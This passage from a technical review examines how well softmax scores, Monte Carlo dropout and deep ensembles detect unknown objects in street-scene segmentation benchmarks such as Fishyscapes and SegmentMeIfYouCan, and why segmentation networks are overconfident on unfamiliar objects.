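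| Benchmark | Score | Network | Listed mIoU on Cityscapes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes | Maximum softmax probability, softmax entropy | DeepLabv3+ with Xception | 80.3 |
| Fishyscapes | Monte Carlo dropout | The same design with dropout layers, retrained | 73.8 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Maximum softmax probability | DeepLabv3+ with WideResNet38 | 90.3 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Monte Carlo dropout | DeepLabv3+ with Xception | 80.3 |
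| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Deep ensemble | Not listed | Not listed |

Xception and WideResNet38 are backbones. A backbone is the large part of a network that extracts features from the image. A smaller part, the head, turns those features into logits.

The 80.3% accuracy listed for dropout in SegmentMeIfYouCan is probably too high, because it seems to be the accuracy of the network without dropout. Chan and colleagues list the same figure for all three methods they ran on the Xception network, and describe these as the versions first presented in Fishyscapes. Blum and colleagues reported 80.3% for the network without dropout, and 73.8% after retraining it with dropout layers.

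The softmax network's 90.3% is also too high, for a different reason. *Improving Semantic Segmentation via Video Propagation and Label Relaxation* (2018), which introduced the network, reports 83.5% on the hidden Cityscapes test images, even with predictions averaged over resized and mirrored copies of each image. A network would not normally score almost seven points higher on validation images than on test images.

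The choice of validation cities likely explains the 90.3%. The standard Cityscapes split sets aside Münster, Lindau and Frankfurt for validation, but *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* reports in an appendix that the network's developers set aside Mönchengladbach, Strasbourg and Stuttgart instead. The standard validation cities were then presumably among the training images, so the 90.3% would largely measure performance on images the network had already seen.

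A second network of the same design in the appendix, which its developers trained on the standard split, reaches 81.8%. Its training left out two techniques from the full recipe, but those added only about two points in the developers' own tests on another backbone, so most of the 8.5-point difference seems to come from the split. On the hidden test images, the original DeepLabv3+ has an mIoU of 82.1%, so the gap between the two unmodified networks is probably much smaller than ten points, though the dropout version trails by more.

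The leaked cities cannot have inflated the softmax results on RoadAnomaly21 or RoadObstacle21, because those photographs don't come from Cityscapes and the leak put no anomalies into the training data. They could have inflated the results on FS Static, where objects are pasted onto Cityscapes images. If some of those images show the leaked cities, the network is likely to be unusually confident about the background, which would make the pasted objects stand out more.

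Pre-training is another difference, and it may matter more than the split. The WideResNet38 network was trained on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 18,000 street scenes labelled with 65 classes, before it was trained on the 2,975 Cityscapes images. Chan and colleagues mention no such step for the Xception network. The softmax score may therefore have benefited from training on a wider variety of streets. Some of the benchmark's "unknown" objects may even have been labelled classes in that earlier training, since the Mapillary list is much longer than the Cityscapes list.

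### What a weaker network can explain

A less accurate network mislabels more ordinary pixels and makes uncertain predictions for more of them, so more of these pixels score as high as the real anomalies. This could explain part of dropout's poor result on RoadObstacle21. It would also fit dropout's poor result on plain grey asphalt, which is not an unusual surface.

But the choice of network doesn't fully explain the results. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, Chan and colleagues used the same two networks, and dropout had the higher AP. On Fishyscapes, dropout beat the softmax scores on every dataset even though retraining had lowered its network's mIoU by 6.5 points. If anything, the Fishyscapes table understates how well dropout could do on a network that kept its accuracy.

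A weak network also doesn't explain softmax's poor results, because softmax ran on the most accurate network in both benchmarks. SynBoost used the same network, WideResNet38, and had twice the AP of softmax on RoadAnomaly21. The best entry in the original comparison also started from that network and scores pixels by softmax entropy. Its retraining lowered the listed mIoU only from 90.3% to 89.3%. So this network can give unfamiliar objects a high entropy, but ordinary training on Cityscapes does not make it do so.

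The network without the leaked cities gives results as poor as those in the benchmarks. On the validation images of FS Lost and Found, its softmax entropy has an AP of 8.8% and an FPR95 of 47.8%. On RoadAnomaly, maximum softmax probability has an AP of 20.2% and an FPR95 of 68.0%, and entropy has an AP of 22.1% and an FPR95 of 67.4%. RoadAnomaly is an older set of web photographs that Chan and colleagues later extended into RoadAnomaly21.

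(The appendix gives maximum softmax probability identical figures on both Fishyscapes sets, an AP of 11.8% and an FPR95 of 32.6%. They are close to the entropy results on FS Static, 15.2% and 31.7%, and far from the entropy results on FS Lost and Found. The entry for FS Lost and Found is probably a copying error.)

### Choices in the scores themselves

When Chan and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with mutual information, they changed both the number of predictions and the quantity they calculated from them.

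Mutual information leaves out the uncertainty in each network's own prediction, as in the toy case where both members gave 50/50. An ensemble scored this way can do worse than each of its members. Comparing predictive entropy, which includes that uncertainty, with softmax entropy is a fairer test of whether several networks are better than one.

Using mutual information as the score could explain why the ensemble and dropout sometimes did worse than softmax. It probably can't explain why the ensemble was close to chance on RoadAnomaly21 and FS Lost and Found, because dropout used the same score and its AP was well above chance on all four datasets.

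The number of samples is a smaller issue. Chan and colleagues seem to have used about ten dropout passes, since dropout took 19.7 seconds per image and a single-pass method on the same backbone took 2.0 seconds. Kendall and Gal had used 50. With only ten, the estimate of disagreement is noisier, which could make the ranking of pixels less accurate. But more passes would only bring the score closer to the network's average disagreement at each pixel. If that average is no higher on a tyre than on a wet patch of road, extra passes won't separate them.

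The position of the dropout layers determines what can change between passes. If dropout is active only near the output, every pass starts from the same image features, and the passes can differ only in how they classify those features. Dropout earlier in the network makes the features vary too, so the passes can differ more. However, engineers normally have to train the network with these earlier layers in place, and the Fishyscapes figures show that this can reduce accuracy. A poor result for dropout therefore applies to the particular arrangement of layers tested, and both benchmarks use the same arrangement.

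### Tests that keep the network design fixed

The cleanest evidence on ensembles comes from a comparison in which every method uses the same network design and training data. Galesso, Bravo and colleagues ran it in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), using the two datasets of the CAOS benchmark from Hendrycks and colleagues' *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. StreetHazards consists of synthetic street scenes with anomalous objects. BDD-Anomaly uses real photographs from American roads and treats three ordinary classes, including motorcycles and bicycles, as anomalies by leaving them out of the training data, so they appear only in the test.

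BDD-Anomaly is a narrower test than RoadAnomaly21, and Chan and colleagues criticise its small range of objects and its labelling mistakes. Still, it covers more varied conditions than Fishyscapes, including snow, rain and night scenes. Random scores would have an AP of about 1% on its 810 test images, based on the pixel counts that Chan and colleagues publish.

Galesso and colleagues compared a single network with a deep ensemble and a multi-head ensemble, which takes less compute than a deep ensemble because it duplicates only the output heads. Their own method, MOoSe, also adds heads to one network, but each head uses a different amount of context around the pixel. The table shows their results for DeepLabV3 with a ResNet50 backbone.

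| Method and score (AP / FPR95, in %) | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, maximum softmax probability | 9.1 / 22.4 | 7.0 / 22.5 |
| Deep ensemble, maximum softmax probability | 10.2 / 21.1 | 7.6 / 21.5 |
| Single network, entropy | 11.9 / 22.1 | 10.2 / 20.6 |
| Multi-head ensemble, entropy | 12.6 / 21.1 | 10.6 / 23.5 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 13.4 / 20.6 | 11.4 / 19.3 |
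| MOoSe, entropy | 15.4 / 19.9 | 12.6 / 19.3 |

The deep ensemble always does slightly better than the single network. Galesso and colleagues also ran the comparison with a larger backbone, ResNet101. Across both backbones, both datasets and both softmax scores, the ensemble raises AP by 0.6 to 2.3 points and lowers FPR95 by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Most of these gains are probably real, because when they repeated the MOoSe runs three times, AP had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points with this network design. They don't report the standard deviation for the ensemble.

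Replacing maximum softmax probability with entropy on a single network takes almost no extra computation and raises AP by 2.7 to 3.5 points, more than the ensemble adds in any of the eight comparisons. SegmentMeIfYouCan included only maximum softmax probability for the plain network, so its tables probably understate softmax's performance slightly.

The ensemble makes almost no practical difference. BDD-Anomaly has about 98 normal pixels for every anomalous one. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, the single network's entropy flags about 21 normal pixels for each anomalous pixel it catches, and the ensemble's entropy flags about 20.

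Galesso and colleagues show a StreetHazards image in which a single network confidently labels a large unknown object "car". The five networks in the ensemble mostly agree on the class, so their average is nearly as confident as the single network. Mutual information would be even less useful there, since it depends on disagreement between the networks.

These results make the ensemble in SegmentMeIfYouCan look unusual. When the design and data are the same, an ensemble does slightly better than one network, but that ensemble was near chance on two datasets where softmax was not. The most likely cause is something specific to that ensemble, such as one or more badly trained members, perhaps made worse by the use of mutual information. The CAOS figures are therefore a better guide to how much an ensemble helps, and even there the ensemble is far from a usable detector.

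### How much the training data can change

Replacing ResNet50 with the deeper ResNet101 changed the single network's AP by less than 0.2 points on both datasets. Switching to Lawin, a transformer that uses attention to relate distant parts of the image, raised the AP of softmax entropy on StreetHazards from 11.9% to 18.2%. But FPR95 fell only from 22.1% to 20.8%, so false alarms at high recall were about as common as before.

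On BDD-Anomaly, the transformer Lawin did worse than DeepLabV3 with MOoSe and the largest-logit score, but slightly better with the two plain softmax scores. Its entropy had an AP of 10.9%, against 10.2% for DeepLabV3. Galesso and colleagues describe Lawin as worse on this dataset and suggest that it handles small objects badly because it cuts the image into patches.

Training data seems to matter more than the choice of score. For RoadAnomaly, Galesso and colleagues used a network trained on BDD100K, the large American driving dataset that BDD-Anomaly is drawn from. The two networks in the table below differ in more than their training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

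| Network and score on RoadAnomaly | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38 trained on Cityscapes, maximum softmax probability | 20.2 | 68.0 |
| WideResNet38 trained on Cityscapes, entropy | 22.1 | 67.4 |
| Network trained on BDD100K, maximum softmax probability | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| Network trained on BDD100K, entropy | 32.0 | 49.1 |

Changing the network raises entropy's AP by about ten points, at least four times what a deep ensemble added in the CAOS tests. The share of normal pixels that entropy wrongly flags falls from two thirds to a half. A plausible reason is that BDD100K shows streets in more kinds of weather and light than Cityscapes, so fewer ordinary scenes would differ much from the network's training images.

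The same network also did well on the ten validation images of RoadAnomaly21. Maximum softmax probability had an AP of 54.8%, compared with 40.4% for Chan and colleagues' network, and entropy had 62.3%. Ten images are weak evidence, but Galesso and colleagues also submitted MOoSe with entropy to the hidden test, where it had an AP of 51.7% and an FPR95 of 44.0%. MOoSe's entropy was only 3.4 points ahead of plain entropy on the validation images, so plain entropy on this network would probably have scored well above the 28.0% that SegmentMeIfYouCan reports for softmax on the hidden test.

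So the published softmax result on RoadAnomaly21 depends on the network and its training data as well as the scoring formula. Another network can plausibly do much better with the same formula, but the detector would still be weak. MOoSe's 44.0% means 2.8 false pixels for each correct one, on a dataset with unusually large anomalies. Its component-level F1 was 10.7%, compared with 5.9% for softmax and 34.5% for the best entry in the original comparison.

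### Networks from recent years

Newer segmentation systems often start from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on a very broad collection of images. Its training images are far more varied than those of a network trained on street scenes, so its uncertainty might be more useful. Two studies from 2026 combined the older scores with foundation models, but only one included unknown objects.

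In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026), Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich took the pre-trained encoder of SAM2, a foundation model for segmentation, added a small decoder and trained the whole network on the Cityscapes classes. For dropout, they used a dropout layer with a rate of 20% just before the output and ran ten passes. They replaced the full deep ensemble with a sub-ensemble of ten decoders that share one encoder. All methods, including the single network, used entropy as the uncertainty score.

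They tested these methods on ordinary Cityscapes images and on versions with synthetic rain and fog. This is a change of domain, in which the streets look different but every object still belongs to a class the network knows. The tests therefore measure whether the score is high on mislabelled pixels, not whether it is high on unexpected objects such as a tyre. The table gives one of their measures, the share of mislabelled pixels whose uncertainty is above the median for their image.

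| Method | Cityscapes: mIoU / errors above median (%) | Synthetic rain | Synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6 / 76.2 | 46.7 / 80.9 | 54.0 / 80.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.1 / 80.2 | 49.4 / 78.3 | 54.5 / 81.4 |
| Sub-ensemble | 74.4 / 91.7 | 45.7 / 83.2 | 51.1 / 89.5 |

The test is lenient, which makes the percentages look high. Half of the pixels in an image score above the median by definition, so random scores would catch about 50% of the errors. A result of 80% means that flagging half of the image catches 80% of the errors. The anomaly benchmarks measure how many false alarms a method raises when it catches 95% of the anomalous pixels.

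Dropout did slightly better than the single network on clear images and in fog, but slightly worse in rain, and it took eleven times as long per image (656 milliseconds against 59). The sub-ensemble marked errors best in all three conditions, at about five times the running time and with some loss of accuracy. Evidential learning, which trains the network to output its own uncertainty in a single pass, did worst, with 51.1% on clear images, about the level of guessing.

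The foundation model did not keep the network accurate in bad weather either. The single network's mIoU fell from 76.6% to 46.7% in synthetic rain. Landgraf and colleagues ran these tests with the smallest SAM2 encoder, but report the same trends with larger ones. Their results suggest that an ensemble's extra uncertainty can help find errors on known classes, but don't directly show whether it helps detect unknown objects.

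### The 2026 test with unknown objects

Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, did include unknown objects. They used Mask2Former, a segmentation network that predicts regions and a class for each one instead of classifying every pixel separately. As backbones they used the older ResNet50, the transformer Swin-B and the foundation model DINOv2. For dropout they kept the single network's trained weights and only switched the dropout layers on, so the comparison avoids the retraining problem in Fishyscapes. These layers were all in the head, with a dropout rate of 10%, and they tried 3, 5 and 10 passes. They didn't test deep ensembles.

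The test images were Cityscapes scenes with an added object from a class outside the training set. Smith and Ferrie combined the uncertainty of all the pixels in an image into a single number and measured how well it separated these scenes from scenes without an added object, which is a different question from the one in the benchmarks. The area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.95 across networks and methods.

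Sampling methods such as dropout often improved on the single network by more than 10% in this test. In the supplement to *U-SEG*, mutual information was clearly the best of the measures tested. This is the most favourable recent result for dropout, and it weakens the suspicion that mutual information was the wrong choice in the benchmarks. But there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

One is the task. A score for the whole image can show that something in the scene is unusual, but not where it is. It can also succeed when the object scores no higher than the edges of a distant fence, as long as the total goes up. The pixel tests in Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan penalise methods that score the object no higher than such edges.

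Another problem is that the objects were edited into the images. As with FS Static, a score could react to traces of the editing instead of the object. There, too, dropout did far better than on real photographs.

The comparison also favours sampling slightly. Smith and Ferrie chose the best uncertainty measure for each setting after seeing the results, whereas an engineer has to choose one before the unknown object appears. They reasonably wanted to show each method at its best, but they could choose among eleven measures with several samples and only six with a single network, so sampling had more chances to score well by chance.

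Smith and Ferrie also tested samples from earlier video frames, and these did exceptionally well. They point out that this result is partly an artefact, because the added object is missing from the earlier frames, so any comparison between frames reveals it.

DINOv2, the newest backbone, tended to trail the other two on unknown objects. This could be a training problem, since the team had trouble getting good results from it at all. On Cityscapes, its mIoU was 75.2%, compared with 77.4% for the older ResNet50. On ADE20K, a more varied dataset, a smaller DINOv2 was ahead by 50.1% to 45.8%. Smith and Ferrie conclude that the street datasets are too uniform to train DINOv2 well. Its weak result here is therefore poor evidence against foundation models in general.

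Results from the BRAVO challenge, a competition on the reliability of segmentation networks, suggest that newer networks do help. Its tasks covered unknown objects, bad weather and calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its actual accuracy. Smith and Ferrie report that entries built on foundation models, some of them on DINOv2, dominated its rankings. They could not reproduce this lead and don't settle on a cause, but they note that the two experiments used different procedures. Because the challenge ranked complete entries, we also can't tell how much of the lead came from better backbones and how much from better scores.

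For pixel-level detection of unknown objects, the transformer results of Galesso and colleagues are the closest comparison of an older and a newer network design using the same score. Average precision (AP) improved with the newer design, but false alarms at high recall barely changed.

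## Why is a network confident about an object it has never seen?

A common explanation for the benchmark results, which Chan and colleagues give at the start of their paper, is that neural networks are overconfident on unfamiliar input. Experiments suggest that this overconfidence comes more from the features a network learns and what its training rewards than from the effect described by the theorem they cite. The theorem is sound, but it concerns inputs that differ from the training data in one particular way, and a dog on a road doesn't differ in that way.

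### Softmax compares classes only with one another

Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, −4 and −4 (0.987, 0.007 and 0.007), although the second set shows very little evidence for any class. It is the first set minus 9, and the 9 cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c-9}}{\sum_k e^{z_k-9}} = \frac{e^{-9}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{-9}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

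Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Every score calculated from those probabilities therefore loses the overall level of the logits, whereas a score based on the largest logit keeps it.

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) writes a classifier's output as the probability of a class given the image and the assumption that the class is a familiar one. A 99% for "road" therefore means that road is by far the best match among the 19 familiar classes, which can be true even of a tyre lying on asphalt.

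But this can't be the full explanation, because it doesn't show why one logit is often much larger than the rest. A network could output 19 nearly equal logits for a dog, and the entropy would then be high.

### A theorem about inputs far from the training data

One possible reason is that many networks use ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. ReLUs are the most common building block of the networks in the benchmarks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks almost always become arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from the training data.

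The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU is either on or off for a given input $x$. As long as none of them switches, the logits are $Vx + b$ for some fixed matrix $V$ and vector $b$. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own $V$ and $b$.

Multiplying all the pixel values of an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ gives inputs $\alpha x$ that lie on a straight line leading away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can never return to a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

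In that last region, the gap between the leading class $k$ and any other class $j$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (b_k - b_j)$$

where $v_k$ and $v_j$ are the rows of $V$ for the two classes. The second part is fixed and the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the gap grows without limit and the softmax probability of class $k$ tends to 1. With two classes and logits of $2a$ and $a$, for example, the leading class has a probability of 0.73 at $a = 1$, 0.993 at $a = 5$ and 0.99995 at $a = 10$. The ratio between the logits is the same each time, but softmax depends on the difference.

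The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, since two classes with identical rows would keep a constant gap between their logits. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax doesn't prevent the overconfidence, because it only slows the growth of the gap.

The result depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to stored examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from its training data, although it uses the same softmax. The high confidence of ReLU networks far from their training data is one motivation for Bayesian methods and ensembles.

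The team also checked the theorem on trained image classifiers. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

### A dog is not far away in this sense

A camera image cannot move far along such a line, because its pixel values have a maximum. A pixel at 40% of full brightness reaches that maximum when multiplied by 2.5. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. A dog's pixel values are in the same range as those of the road around it, so the dog isn't training data multiplied by a large number.

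Multiplying an image's pixel values can produce high confidence even within the allowed range. When noise images were multiplied and then cut back to the maximum value, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the results still got more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, however, about 88% of the noise values would hit the maximum, leaving a mostly saturated image with scattered darker specks. This shows that a network can be very confident about an absurd but valid image, but it doesn't show that the same thing happens when the network sees a dog.

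The failures also occur in networks the theorem doesn't cover, which suggests that they have another cause. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so a transformer is not piecewise linear and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Yet Lawin, the transformer that Galesso and colleagues tested, produced almost as many false alarms at high recall as the older convolutional network.

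The other comes from Hein and colleagues' attempt to fix the problem. They retrained their networks with noise images mixed in and penalised confidence on those images. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variant that made the network most confident and penalised confidence on that instead. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, which cannot be lower than 10%.

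| Test images (average confidence, in %) | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Other objects (ImageNet) | 75.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the stronger training reduced confidence on noise to the minimum but hardly changed confidence on other natural photographs. Hein and colleagues remark that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the familiar ones. Networks trained on house numbers did become less confident about photographs of objects, from 73.2% to 43.5%, so the training sometimes helps with photographs too. A dog in a street scene seems closer to the CIFAR-10 case, because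 the familiar and unfamiliar images are both natural pictures.

The effect of resemblance is clearest in the digit classifier. With ordinary training, its average confidence was 99% on digits, 82% on letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on small grey photographs. Among the images that weren't digits, confidence was highest on letters, which look most like digits. If extrapolation were the main cause, we might expect it to be highest on the strangest images instead.

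### Familiar features in unfamiliar objects

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) that the usual two-dimensional drawings of overconfident networks are misleading, because the most obvious way to make a point unusual in two dimensions is to move it far outwards, and a network has no features to extract. They propose thinking of a deep network as a filter that lets through only what helps to tell the training classes apart.

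Let $h$ be the list of feature values that the network passes to its last layer, and $w_c$ the weights of that layer for class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h = \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between $w_c$ and $h$. The length of $h$ reflects how strongly the learned features are present, and a small angle means that they occur in the combination typical of class $c$. An unfamiliar image tends to contain fewer of these features, so $h$ is shorter and the gaps between logits shrink. If logits of 10, 5 and 5 fall to half their size, the top probability drops from 0.987 to 0.86, and at a quarter of their size it is 0.64.

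This would explain why softmax did reasonably well in early tests on small images. Pearce and colleagues illustrated the filter by training a network on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels and then showing it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all contained rough traces of digits.

The account also predicts that softmax will fail when an unfamiliar object has the features of a known class, because $h$ will then be long and point in a familiar direction. *Fishyscapes* shows a tiger labelled "person", which may be such a case, since Cityscapes has no animal class and training on it does little to teach a network what separates an animal from a pedestrian. In the extreme, the object and a known class give the same $h$, and no score calculated from $h$ can separate them. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap, and others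 call it feature collapse.

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed a closely related idea, the "familiarity hypothesis", that these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that such detectors will therefore consistently miss anomalies whose novelty lies in features the network does not represent well. A flat, grey metal plate on the road might be an example, since it looks like the asphalt around it and training on Cityscapes may not teach a network to represent the difference.

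Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) add in *COSTARR* that some useful information may reach the last layer and get lost there. Training makes some weights small because the corresponding features don't help separate the known classes, but those features might have separated known objects from unknown ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after the weights are applied, and beat earlier methods on image classification.

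### How much each cause contributes

Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much each of the two causes contributes. They trained a network on each of five small-image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar input. They then compared softmax entropy with a density score, which estimates how densely the training images populate the area around $h$. The density score can detect an unfamiliar image that gets a confident prediction if few training images lie near its $h$. They therefore attribute the density score's improvement over entropy to extrapolation, and the remaining errors to overlap. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50%.

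| Trained on | Softmax entropy | Density score | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but only 10.7 fits the other columns and the mean.)

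On average, overlap is a larger cause of failure than extrapolation. Extrapolation matters more on the two simplest datasets, but overlap matters more on all three sets of colour photographs, which are closer to street scenes. The split is rough because any weakness of the density estimate counts as overlap, so the overlap figure of 7.4 is probably too high, and the extrapolation column also includes confusion with ambiguous training images. Pearce and colleagues also chose datasets with little ambiguity and warn that softmax may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

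Networks that started from broad pre-training had much less overlap. Pearce and colleagues adapted a network pre-trained on ImageNet to five new collections, including satellite pictures, pets and flowers. Entropy reached 99.5% and the density score almost 100%. These are different and probably easier tasks, so pre-training may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result is consistent with the higher average precision (AP) of the network trained on BDD100K's more varied streets.

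For road scenes, the closest equivalent to Pearce and colleagues' test is a Fishyscapes method that estimates how common a pixel's features are among Cityscapes pixels. Blum and colleagues applied it to a layer near the output of the same unmodified network they used for softmax. On FS Lost and Found, its AP was 3.0%, compared with 2.9% for entropy, and its FPR95 was 32.9%, compared with 44.8%. Extrapolation may account for some of the false alarms, but removing softmax didn't produce a usable detector. This test is weaker than Pearce and colleagues' because unfamiliar scenery also affects the score.

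In an appendix, Blum and colleagues plotted the features of individual pixels from two images. The unknown object's features formed a separate group in the image where the detector worked, and were closer to those of known classes in the image where it failed. This is what we would expect if overlapping features caused the failure, but there are only two images, and Blum and colleagues say the density model might be at fault instead.

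### Retraining the same network to be uncertain

Ordinary training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the correct class of each labelled pixel. All of those pixels belong to known classes, so nothing in the training rewards low confidence on other objects. The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from changing the training while keeping the network design and the score the same.

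Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2021), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, added such a reward. Their method is the best entry in the original SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison, which starts from the same WideResNet38 network as the plain softmax score. They continued training that network with this loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\big(-\log p_y\big) + \lambda\,\Big(-\tfrac{1}{19}\sum_{c}\log p_c\Big)$$

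The first part is the usual loss on Cityscapes pixels, where $y$ is the correct class. The second part applies to objects that stand in for the unknown. It is lowest when all 19 classes have the same probability, which is also when entropy is highest. For example, if the network gives a stand-in pixel 90% for "road" and splits the rest equally among the other 18 classes, the second part is 4.9, compared with 2.9 if all 19 classes are equal. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.9 for this network.

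The stand-ins came from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The team removed images containing people, cars or any other Cityscapes class, which left 46,751. In each of four rounds of training, they mixed 297 randomly chosen COCO images with the 2,975 Cityscapes images, so the network saw fewer than 1,200 COCO images in total.

The table compares the results with those of Blum and colleagues, who used the same idea but took their stand-ins from the void pixels of Cityscapes. An asterisk means the figure before retraining is for maximum softmax probability. All other figures are for softmax entropy.

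| Test images | Stand-ins | AP before → after (%) | FPR95 before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS Lost and Found | Cityscapes void | 2.9 → 1.7 | 44.8 → 30.6 |
| FS Static | Cityscapes void | 15.4 → 27.5 | 39.8 → 23.6 |
| FS Static, validation | COCO | 28 → 81 | 18 → 5 |
| LostAndFound | COCO | 46 → 76 | 35 → 9 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | COCO | 28.0* → 85.5 | 72.0* → 15.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 | COCO | 15.7* → 85.1 | 16.6* → 0.8 |
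| FS Lost and Found, validation | COCO | 5.6* → 44.3 | 40.5* → 37.7 |

After retraining, the threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels on RoadObstacle21 gives about three false pixels for each correct one, down from 57. At the 0.5 setting, the retrained network finds 211 of the 388 obstacles with 158 false alarms, while the original found 62 with 1,503 false alarms. Only a little of this improvement comes from using entropy instead of maximum softmax probability, since entropy was about three points better in Galesso and colleagues' tests and the AP here rose by 57 and 69 points.

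Softmax still discards the overall level of the logits, but this does less harm once the network has learned to make the logits nearly equal on unfamiliar objects. Retraining lowered this network's mIoU by one point. It lowered the mIoU of a weaker network, DualGCN, by four points and raised its AP on LostAndFound only from 36% to 51%.

The experiment doesn't show whether overlap was the original problem, because the retraining adjusted the whole network. It might have created new features for unfamiliar objects, or it might have led the last layer to use existing ones. The second explanation is plausible because the retraining consisted of only four short rounds at a low learning rate, and it would fit Rabinowitz and colleagues' idea that the last layer discards useful information.

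On the FS Lost and Found validation set, AP rose eightfold but FPR95 barely changed, so the hardest objects were still about as hard to separate from the background.

The improvement is also more modest when measured by counting objects. On LostAndFound, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk treated any overlap with an object as a detection. At the threshold where the original network did best, it missed 1,084 objects and raised 158 false alarms. At the same threshold, the retrained network missed 613 and raised 327. To reduce both numbers, they needed to add a small linear model that rejects flagged regions based on their shape and softmax values. With this model and a lower entropy threshold, the retrained network missed 308 objects and raised 290 false alarms.

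### Why the void pixels helped so little

Void pixels produced a much smaller gain, and on FS Lost and Found the AP fell. The experiments used different networks and training schedules, so the stand-ins may not explain the whole difference. But Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk also blame the void pixels, which they found too uniform and too specific to Cityscapes to prepare a network for other datasets. Void in Cityscapes includes street lights, the backs of traffic signs, distant mountains and parts of the recording car. Few of these look like a lost tyre, and they appear in similar places in many images.

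Blum and colleagues also trained a network to treat void pixels as a separate class. It reached an AP of 10.3% on FS Lost and Found, higher than the network trained to raise entropy on those pixels, but its mIoU was 70.4%, almost ten points lower than the unmodified network's. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, the same method reached an AP of 36.8% on RoadAnomaly21 but only 9.2% on RoadObstacle21, so it did not generalize well to new road surfaces.

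### Does the network learn novelty or a list of objects?

A network trained with COCO objects as stand-ins may have learned only to recognise those objects, in which case it would fail on anything that looks different. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk point out that their test images contain dogs, which look somewhat like the cats in the training images. Most of the objects in RoadAnomaly21 are animals, and COCO has many animals, so this resemblance could partly explain the 85.5% there.

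They reply that the training and test images come from separate datasets built for different purposes, and that some test objects, such as styrofoam and bloated plastic bags, have no counterpart in training. Results on RoadObstacle21 support this, since it contains sleighs and tree stumps, which are not COCO categories, and the AP is as high there as on RoadAnomaly21. The small number of COCO images also makes simple memorisation unlikely.

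However, the void experiments show that the choice of stand-ins matters a great deal. If any unfamiliar pixels could teach a network to recognize unfamiliar objects, void pixels should have worked better than they did. A more cautious reading is that the network learns to be uncertain about things that look somewhat like the stand-ins, and that COCO is varied enough for those things to include many road hazards. A car maker could not be sure in advance that they would include a new hazard.

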